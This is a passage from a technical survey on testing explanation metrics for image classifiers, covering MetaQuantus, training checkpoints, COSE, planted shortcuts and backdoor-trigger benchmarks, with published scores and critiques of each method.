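Both bad metrics fail as expected. The constant metric never changes under strong noise, and the random metric is unstable under weak noise.

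A constant metric is useless but still averages 0.50, so averages in the lower half of the scale mean very little. In the MNIST input test, the pointing game gets the same four scores as the constant metric. Entropy also averages 0.50, and sparseness and relevance mass accuracy score slightly lower. µF is only 0.04 above the constant metric.

The random metric is also worse than chance because of how Hedström and colleagues built it. They drew its scores from distributions with means between −100,000 and −1 before the noise, and between 0 and 1 afterwards. The later scores are almost always higher, so the share worsened is zero. A metric that ignored its inputs could not consistently score the damaged condition higher.

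If all the random scores came from one distribution, the chance levels would be different. A score would get worse about half the time. The p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so score stability and score reaction would both average about 0.5. Rank stability would be $1/L$, because each of the $L$ ranks is equally likely. With six methods, the overall average would be about 0.42.

By this standard, µF's rank stability of 0.19 on MNIST is barely above the chance level of 0.17. The chance level also changes with the number of methods. It is 0.25 with four methods and 0.50 with two, and this increase adds 0.06 to the average of a random metric. Hedström and colleagues varied the set of methods and found only a limited effect on the averages of real metrics, but comparisons between studies should still use the same number of methods.

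### P-values as scores

Averaging p-values causes a more serious problem, because a p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the change. With 1,024 images, the signed-rank test can detect a shift far too small to matter.

For example, after weak weight noise on MNIST, the entropy metric ranked the explanation methods exactly as before, with a rank stability of 1.00, but its score stability was 0.01, almost the worst possible. The noise must have moved nearly all the scores slightly in the same direction, which produced a tiny p-value without changing any ranks.

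The opposite problem occurs with strong noise. If a metric's score got worse on 58% of 1,024 images and better on the rest, by similar amounts, the p-value would be close to zero and the score reaction close to 1, even though the score moved in the wrong direction on 42% of the images.

Metrics that involve random sampling have an advantage over entropy here because their randomness hides tiny shifts from the test. Their p-values after weak noise should therefore average about 0.5, and in the MNIST weight test, the score stability of µF, pixel-flipping, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate is between 0.48 and 0.55. But these metrics can hardly do better, because an average near 1 requires almost identical scores each time. Even an ideal metric of this kind would get a meta-consistency of only about 0.88.

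Hedström and colleagues suggest that the robustness and randomisation families do well because their definitions already include some randomness. If this randomness helps by hiding small shifts, the good results reflect a weakness of the test and are not evidence that these metrics are better. Reporting the size of the change instead, for example relative to the gap between explanation methods, would avoid this problem.

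### Two levels of damage

MetaQuantus compares weak noise with strong noise but tests no levels in between. It therefore can't show whether a metric falls steadily as a classifier gets worse, which Fel and Vigouroux tried to test with noise at 5, 10 and 30%. A metric that collapsed at the first noticeable damage could get the same score as one that responded only to near-total destruction.

The user also chooses the noise strength. For ImageNet, *Tutorial SFB Spring School 2023* (2023) sets the strong weight noise to 2.0 and the strong input noise to 5.0. In Hedström's 2024 tutorial they are 0.5 and 3.0. A standard deviation of 0.5 reverses the sign of only about 2% of the weights, compared with 31% at 2.0. Both levels of weight noise may be enough to change most predictions, but the higher one damages the network much more.

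A changed prediction is an imperfect criterion because an image classified with low confidence needs very little noise to get a new label, and the network may still be using the same parts of it. The share worsened also relies on the undamaged explanation scoring close to the best possible, so that damage can only lower the score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always hold, and do not expect real metrics to reach 1.

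### Reliable but not valid

The four components measure reliability and responsiveness. None of them requires the metric to measure what its name promises.

A third bad metric, which Hedström and colleagues did not try, shows how serious this is. Suppose a metric does not use the explanation map and returns only the network's confidence in the original class plus a fixed bonus for each explanation method, such as 0.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.2 for Integrated Gradients. The methods' ranks would never change, and almost every score would fall when strong noise changes the prediction. Even with a score stability of zero, this metric would average about 0.75, while the best of the ten real metrics on MNIST, the local Lipschitz estimate, averages 0.74 over the two tests.

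The same caution applies to the finding that metrics from one family have similar profiles. Hedström and colleagues correlated the four components between metrics and found higher correlations within families than across them. They contrast this with the low agreement that Tomsett and colleagues found between faithfulness metrics. However, two metrics can respond to noise in the same way and still disagree about every explanation. In one of Hedström and colleagues' examples, µF and pixel-flipping rank the same three methods, and the gradient comes first by one metric and last by the other.

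The profiles at least seem to carry over between architectures. Hedström and colleagues repeated the test for four localisation metrics on a ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and found similar profiles. The pointing game did poorly on all three networks.

### Later use

The 2024 averages of 0.61 to 0.65 for the original MPRT and its two repaired versions also came from MetaQuantus. These scores are modest, since a constant metric gets 0.50. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) tries to improve existing metrics by adding QGE, which compares an explanation with its inverse, and reports that this makes their results statistically more reliable.

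The ready-made experiments in MetaQuantus cover only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the pasted digits and ImageNet, so anyone with other images has to extend the code. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, the library of explanation metrics that MetaQuantus relies on, recommend a simpler precaution that any user can take, which is to include a random explanation as a control and check that the chosen metric behaves sensibly on their network and images.

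## Half-trained models as naturally weaker classifiers

Training a network usually takes many passes through the data (epochs), and software can save the weights after each one as a checkpoint. Early checkpoints classify badly and later ones usually do better, so one training run provides a series of weaker and stronger classifiers. Researchers don't have to choose how much noise to add, and every network in the series comes from ordinary training.

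Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) built COSE, a score for explanation methods, on this idea. They doubt that anyone can reliably predict how randomising part of a network should change an explanation. They have similar doubts about removing pixels, because the altered images are unlike the training data. COSE therefore uses only training checkpoints and the kinds of image change included in training.

### Consistency, sensitivity and their harmonic mean

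COSE is short for consistency-sensitivity. The consistency part covers image changes that leave the prediction the same. Changes to blur, contrast, brightness or colour should not affect the attribution map at all. If the change flips, rotates or shifts the image, the map should move in the same way, so the software reverses the movement before comparing the maps. With $e_f(x)$ as the map of image $x$ for the final network $f$, and $t$ as the image change,

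$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f(t(x))=f(x)}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(e_f(x),\,t^{-1}(e_f(t(x)))\big)$$

where $t^{-1}$ reverses any movement and $N$ is the number of comparisons.

Sensitivity covers the cases where the prediction does change, either because of the image change or because a checkpoint $f'$ gives the image a different label. The maps should then differ. With $d = 1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ and $K$ comparisons in all,

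$$S=\frac{1}{K}\Big[\sum_{f(t(x))\neq f(x)}d\big(e_f(x),\,t^{-1}(e_f(t(x)))\big)+\sum_{f'(x)\neq f(x)}d\big(e_f(x),\,e_{f'}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2SC}{S+C}\times 100\%$$

A consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give a COSE of 61.5%. Because COSE is a harmonic mean, it is low whenever either part is low. An edge detector might have a consistency of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.05. The plain average is 50%, the same as the constant metric got in MetaQuantus, but the COSE is only 9.5%. Fresh random noise also has a low COSE, because its consistency is close to zero.

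In COSE, "consistency" means that one network's map stays stable when the image changes. ReCo's consistency is closer to COSE's sensitivity, but ReCo also includes networks that agree, while COSE excludes checkpoints that agree with the final network. A method's sensitivity would therefore be no lower if its maps changed as much between agreeing checkpoints as between disagreeing ones.

The sensitivity score also mixes prediction changes caused by altering the image with those caused by switching checkpoints, in proportions that nobody sets. Suppose the average distance between maps is 0.6 for image changes and 0.3 for checkpoint changes. Sensitivity is then 0.45 if the two are equally common, but 0.33 if nine in ten comparisons involve checkpoints, even though the explanation method is the same.

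### Scores for seven explanation methods

Daroya and colleagues used two convolutional architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16. For each architecture, they fine-tuned one version pretrained with labels and one pretrained without them. The datasets were CIFAR-10, EuroSAT, Caltech 101 (objects), CUB200 (200 species of bird) and Oxford 102 (flowers).

Three of the seven explanation methods are new here. BlurIG is a form of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. Guided IG is another form, which changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores for altered copies of the image. Averaged over the five datasets, the published COSE scores (in %) are:

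| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

Grad-CAM ranks first in 65% of the settings and has the best overall score, 64.7%, but BlurIG is close behind at 63.2%. The choice of network affects the results much more than the choice between these two methods. Grad-CAM scores ten points higher on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM++ ranks last on ResNet-50 but second on ConvNeXt.

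Grad-CAM did worst on the birds, with a sensitivity of only 44.0% on ResNet-50. Daroya and colleagues blame its large blobs, which can hide small differences between species. But low sensitivity may sometimes be correct, because a checkpoint that confuses two similar species may rely on the same wing as the final network. A faithful map would then highlight that wing for both networks.

They also compared the maps from partly trained networks with those from the final one. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the maps became clearly more similar as the checkpoint's accuracy rose, while Guided IG showed no significant correlation. Some correlation would be expected even if accuracy had no effect, because a late checkpoint has almost the same weights as the final network. Comparing the checkpoints with the final network of a second training run would avoid this problem but add noise, since *Improving Interpretability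 in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows clearly different maps from networks trained identically except for the random seed.

### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

In COSE, the ranking of explanation methods depends on the network. Similarly, Elangovan and Ting (2026) claim in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that how stable a network's explanations seem during training depends on the explanation method. They compare claiming stability without naming the explanation method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

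The evidence comes from three networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Training updated only the final layer for the first ten epochs and every layer for the next ten. The study compared explanation maps from epochs 8 and 19. At epoch 8 the convolutional layers still had their ImageNet weights, so the comparison is more between general-purpose and specialised features than between early and late stages of the same learning.

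The two explanation methods are closely related, but Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, while LayerCAM weights every position in it separately. The main measure of stability is the overlap between the explanation maps from the two epochs. The software scales each map to between 0 and 1, keeps the area above 0.2, and divides the area the two maps share by the total area they cover together. The F1 score in the table measures classification performance and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

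| | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at epoch 8 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.767 |
| F1 at epoch 19 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Overlap, LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 |
| Correlation, LayerCAM | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.220 |
| Correlation, Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. This reversal is the paper's main result, but it is more fragile than it looks. In a paired test that apparently counts every image equally, the LayerCAM gap between the two networks is only 0.019, an effect Elangovan and Ting themselves class as negligible.

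The overall figures in the table also give rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis accounts for 53% of each figure, although the test set has only 141 tuberculosis images. Within single classes, the order of these two networks changes between the two methods only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 is ahead under both methods for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 is ahead under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity.

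The scores themselves still vary enough between explanation methods to give very different views of the same network. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. For one of these images, it falls from 0.949 to 0.071.

The result depends on the similarity measure as well as the model and the method. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both methods. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap but the lowest correlation. Large highlighted areas could explain this, because two unrelated areas that each cover 87% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.77.

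*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also treats explanation quality as a property of the pair. It ranked networks that detect defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. DenseNet121 had the best F1 score (0.853) but the worst area under the deletion curve (0.525), while a small vision transformer had the worst F1 score (0.747) but the best area (0.211). Lower confidence alone could shrink the deletion area, as in the cat example. But the transformer also did best on insertion, which adds the most important pixels first and rewards a high class score, so low confidence probably doesn't explain the whole result. The transformer's maps came from attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, so the result doesn't show how much is due to the network and how much to the method.

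### How much damage a checkpoint represents

Elangovan and Ting's F1 scores show that the epoch number is a poor measure of how degraded a half-trained model is. By epoch 8, DenseNet201 had nearly reached its best F1 score, while InceptionV3's score would still rise by 0.198. An experimenter can correct for this by saving every checkpoint and choosing those with similar accuracy. With weight noise, the experimenter chooses the amount of noise first and measures the accuracy afterwards.

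The choice of test images can also hide the degradation. Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so that corrected mistakes could not affect the comparison. COSE instead uses only images on which the checkpoint and the final network disagree. Comparing the two groups would show whether maps change more when the prediction changes, which neither study can show alone.

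A more serious problem is that a later checkpoint may be more accurate because it relies more on a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained networks on images with a small white patch whose position gave away the label. The networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on clean ones. With longer training, they relied on the patch even more, and their performance on clean images kept falling. The last checkpoint is therefore the best or one of the worst, depending on whether the test images have the patch. A metric that penalizes reliance on shortcuts should fall during this training, even though accuracy on images with the patch stays high.

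Accuracy on clean data does not always reveal the problem either. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) added a word that gave away the label in 80% of the training examples, then fine-tuned text classifiers for five epochs. The share of attribution on that word peaked around the third epoch, while accuracy on clean text stayed between 84% and 90% across classifiers and tasks.

Dhayalkar also proposes a way to find the epoch at which explanations settle, which could help in choosing checkpoints. The method measures how much the attributions change from each epoch to the next and finds the first two consecutive changes whose average is no higher than the median for the run. It gave epoch 3 in every run. But each run had five epochs, and so only four changes, and if these shrink steadily, the method always gives epoch 3. With changes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the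 median is 0.25, which is exactly the average of the second and third. The result is therefore weak evidence of when the explanations settled.

### Explanation scores and accuracy

The evidence suggests that explanation scores do not always rise with accuracy, so a metric cannot simply be checked against a checkpoint's accuracy. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) used 30,000 small networks that differed in training settings such as the optimiser, and grouped them by accuracy. It measured how much changing a setting altered the predictions and the explanation maps. If maps explain predictions, the two effects should rise and fall together.

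For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the two effects were more strongly correlated in more accurate networks, but still only moderately. Karimi and colleagues then separated the part of the effect on the maps that passed through the prediction from the rest. By this measure, all four methods they tested, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, fell further short of an ideal explanation as accuracy rose. This may be partly because accurate networks make similar predictions, which leaves little variation for the maps to reflect. The networks were separately trained models, not checkpoints, and Karimi and colleagues suggest studying different stages of training next.

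*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) includes one half-trained network by accident. The network, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays and fine-tuned to classify photographs of pets, had not converged after 100 epochs. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the same architecture trained from scratch.

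Yet the localisation scores of the two networks were close. With Grad-CAM, 36% of the highest-ranked pixels were on the animal for the weaker network and 38% for the stronger one. With feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and measures the effect on performance, the weaker network scored slightly higher (32% vs. 29%). The animals fill about 30% of the average picture, so a random map would score about 30%. Scores this close to chance have little room to fall when the classifier gets worse.

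None of these studies computes µF, MeGe or ReCo at successive checkpoints. For MeGe and ReCo, such a test would need no extra training, because the five networks they require pass through many levels of accuracy as they learn. Saving checkpoints and matching them by accuracy across the five networks would provide a graded series of classifiers for each dataset.

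## Planted faults: misleading backgrounds, wrong labels and watermarks

A network trained on data with a planted fault, such as a background that reveals the label, is still accurate on test images with the same fault, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But the experimenter knows the bad reason for its predictions, unlike when a network is degraded by adding noise to its weights, and can check whether an attribution map shows that reason.

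Researchers can also use the known reason to test explanation metrics. If a network relies on the background, a good faithfulness metric should rank a map that highlights the background above one that highlights the animal. Most experiments with planted faults use the known reason to score explanation methods, but only a few check the common metrics against it.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

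In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. It was 94% accurate on ordinary photographs. They then pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained the same architecture on these images. To confirm that the new network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It labelled 97% of them as expected, with sky as bird and bamboo as dog.

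They compared the maps from 15 explanation methods with two answer masks, which are images of what a correct map should look like. The first mask gives full value to every background pixel and zero to the animal. The second differs from method to method. It takes the method's own map of the empty background and blanks out the area that the animal covers. The SSIM scores, averaged over 190 images, include:

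| Method | Similarity to the first mask | Similarity to the second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the SmoothGrad map, and VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. These two methods score the worst with the first mask and the best with the second.

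Their low scores probably come from SSIM, not from the explanations. Suppose a map has a value of 0.3 throughout the background, where the mask has 1. Ignoring a small constant, the factor in SSIM that compares average values is 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.09), or 0.55. Squaring the map lowers its background values to 0.09 and the factor to 0.18. But squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels by absolute attribution, so a measure based on that order would give both maps the same score.

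The second mask avoids this problem but is too easy to match. Matching it shows only that a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal appears in front of it. An edge detector would do well, because it finds the same bamboo stems with or without the dog. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized in the 2018 sanity checks, scores almost as high as the gradient.

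Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal the planted background. To support this fully, they would also need the scores of a network trained on ordinary backgrounds. If that network's maps matched the masks equally well, the high scores would not be evidence that the methods reveal the fault. The only control they report is random noise, which has an SSIM near zero.

### Whether the network ignores the animal

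An accuracy of 97% on empty backgrounds shows that the network can reach the right label from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same dataset and found it highly accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be faithful, even though it scores as wrong under the first mask.

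They point out two further problems with answer masks. If a map highlights all of the bamboo and none of the dog, the edge of the highlighted area still traces the dog's outline, and the network may be using that outline. A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network could recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, and a faithful map would then highlight that empty area. The answer mask therefore has to include every place where a watermark could have appeared.

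### Wrong labels and unfamiliar images

For another fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the bird and dog data, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. For each mislabeled training image, they compared the map from this network with the map from a network trained on the same image with its correct label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong label.

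Similar maps may be correct here. The network reached about 93% accuracy on its training images. If this figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network learned at least a third of the wrong labels but may have ignored the rest. On images whose wrong labels it ignored, it would make the same prediction as the clean network. There are also only two classes, so any evidence for "dog" is evidence against "bird", and a map of absolute values can highlight the same ears and muzzle whichever label the network has learned.

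Ranking the training images by their influence on the network worked better. Adebayo and colleagues had to check only 11% of the ranked images, on average, to find a mislabelled one.

They also tested what happens when a network receives images from another domain. They explained Fashion-MNIST pictures with a network trained on them, then with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The table compares the maps from the right network with those from two of the wrong ones:

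| Method | SSIM, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps from the right network and the digit network are similar by SSIM, but their pixel rankings are uncorrelated. This may be because SSIM is close to 1 wherever both maps are nearly flat, and a map with a few bright pixels is nearly flat almost everywhere. Someone inspecting such maps by eye would probably not notice that they come from different networks.

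A rank correlation near zero is not evidence that the gradient detects unfamiliar images, because two networks that have both learned Fashion-MNIST properly might also give unrelated gradient maps. The gradient's low MeGe on that dataset suggests this.

### How people used the maps

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds that a network had predicted, and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three of the five networks were:

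| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The other two models were a network with re-initialised weights and one tested on breeds it had not been trained on. Participants rejected both of these and the network trained on wrong labels, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

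Participants were less sure about the planted backgrounds. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the network. The study suggests that people use predicted labels when these reveal the problem, and hesitate when they have only the maps. Adebayo and colleagues add that using dog breeds may have encouraged this reliance on labels, because participants could judge the labels for themselves, which most people could not do with X-rays.

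### Faults the user does not know about

The experimenters in these tests chose images that contained the fault, which gave both participants and metrics an advantage. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the case where the user does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

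They also checked more carefully that the networks relied on the mark. They took unmarked images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every mark and class. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on empty backgrounds because the mark has to override the rest of the image.

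The study also includes the control that was missing in 2020. It compares the answer mask, which highlights only the mark, with maps from the faulty network and with maps from a normal network that ignores the mark. All the images contain the hospital tag:

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Knees, faulty | Knees, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
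| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' high scores are misleading without the normal networks' scores for comparison. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of a network that ignores the tag matches the mask better than the map of a network that depends on it. Someone who saw only the faulty network's score of 0.71 would conclude that the gradient had found the fault. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in every column, including those for false alarms. The largest gap between faulty and normal networks is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands.

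Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' maps on images without any mark, the only kind an unsuspecting user would have. High similarity would mean that nothing looks wrong. For the tag, similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps did change. But a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with. A faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the user also needs to look at images that have the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

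In a second user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers as before, but only some of them knew which faults to look for. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Participants who had no warning gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation, compared with 4 when they saw no explanation. Among those who had a warning, the median was 2 with TCAV but still 3 with SmoothGrad, so knowing about the fault did not help people find it in the saliency maps.

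### Relabelling to force the use of one feature

Zhou and colleagues made sure that the network had no good alternative to the planted feature. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the images that had the positive label after this step, for example by adding a watermark. Whatever a network learns about birds, its expected accuracy without the watermark is at most

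$$p^{*}=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the birds are unrelated to the labels, so this limit is 50%. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the watermark, because the probability of getting that many right by guessing is less than one in $10^{40}$. The bird and dog experiment did not have this guarantee.

The score for a map is the share of all attribution that falls inside the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

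$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. It should be close to 100% for a network that uses nothing else.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered regions. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but these regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The maps also showed a watermark more reliably than its absence, so they were more misleading about negative predictions.

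They also followed the networks through training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the score should rise too. The score rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations. This is a better use of checkpoints than comparing their accuracy on ordinary data, because accuracy on the altered data directly measures how much the network depends on the planted feature.

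Raising $r$ makes the birds informative again and weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate that, for a perfect network, the altered region should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the attribution, which is 70% when $r = 0.8$. Although SHAP approximates Shapley values, it followed the expected decline only for watermarks.

### Changing the share of watermarked images

An experimenter can also vary the strength of a planted fault. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images, varying only the share of zebra images that had one. They then divided each test image into named parts, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark, averaged the LRP attribution within each part and ranked the parts.

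Once the share reached 15%, the watermark clearly stood out in the rankings. Accuracy hardly differed between test images with and without watermarks until the share passed 25%. Beyond that point, the gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, while the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. At a gap of 50 points, the network classifies every marked image as a zebra and every unmarked one as a horse, so it is right about all the marked images and half of the unmarked ones.

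The ranking was therefore better at detecting a weak fault, and the accuracy gap was better at measuring a strong one. A rank cannot improve beyond 1, so it can improve only slightly once the watermark is near the top. Even when half the zebras had a watermark, 75% of all training images had none, and the eyes still ranked high because the network depended on them to classify the unmarked animals.

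The graded design also deals with false alarms. The watermark has the same size and colour in every condition, so its sharp edges can't explain why its rank improves as the share increases. An experiment with a single faulty network can't rule out that the edges explain the watermark's rank.

### Backdoors as known reasons

A backdoor is a planted fault borrowed from computer security. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the attacker's label. The experimenter has each image with and without the trigger, and can undo the trigger's effect by restoring the original pixels. This largely avoids the problem of choosing a baseline value.

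In 2020, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, put backdoors into 36 ImageNet networks and tested seven explanation methods. They drew a box around the area that each map highlighted and measured how well it overlapped with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the network returned to the correct label. For a ResNet-50 with a trigger of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner, the two measures disagreed:

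| Method | Overlap with the trigger | Share of predictions restored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Grad-CAM has the lowest overlap but restores every prediction, probably because its large blob covers the trigger and much else. A box around the whole image would also restore every prediction, so this measure needs a limit on the highlighted area. Across all the networks, Lin and colleagues found that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger.

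In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) restore a fixed share of the pixels, from the highest attribution down. They measure how often the network still gives the attacker's label and how much of the trigger lies among the restored pixels. In tests of nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, those based on gradients or on integrating gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method.

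This ranking depends partly on settings. The gradient methods did better with absolute values, while Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities instead of raw class scores. Yang and colleagues chose the better setting for each group before comparing them. A fault that covers a few pixels also favours methods that produce finely detailed maps, and Grad-CAM might do better on a planted background.

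They found that making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate, and that the share of training images with the trigger had only a limited effect. This is compatible with the watermark experiment, where the share mattered a great deal, because a backdoor can work almost every time even if few training images contain it, whereas the zebra networks came to rely on the watermark gradually. The share of marked images is therefore a poor measure of the fault's size unless the experimenter also measures how much the network relies on the mark.

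### Common metrics against planted reasons

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies three standard faithfulness tests to ten explanation methods and a control that picks pixels at random. One test removes the top 10% of pixels from the image, one pastes them onto a black image, and one pastes them onto an image of another class. Each test then measures how the class score changes.

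On MNIST, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a squared and smoothed form of Integrated Gradients clearly did best in the tests. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the tests hardly separated the methods, and removing random pixels lowered the score more than removing the pixels that most methods chose. He and colleagues call this random dominance and attribute it to the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a detector of unusual images flagged 10% of the original test images, 64% of those with pixels removed and 99.99% of those on a black background.

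Their alternative, trend-based testing, creates a graded change and checks whether the maps follow it:

- **Evolving model with a backdoor:** They train a backdoor into a clean network and save checkpoints. As the probability of the attacker's label rises, more of the trigger should appear among the top pixels.
- **Partial trigger:** They show the finished network images with 10% to 100% of the trigger. The trigger's share of the top pixels should again rise with the probability.
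- **Evolving model:** They train an ordinary network from random weights. As the loss settles down, the top pixels should change less from one checkpoint to the next.

The score in each test is the Pearson correlation between the two series. Averaged over the three tests, Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, and occlusion scored 0.75 and 0.71. On MNIST, the same methods scored highest as in the standard tests, so the standard tests seem to work on simple images and fail on more complex ones.

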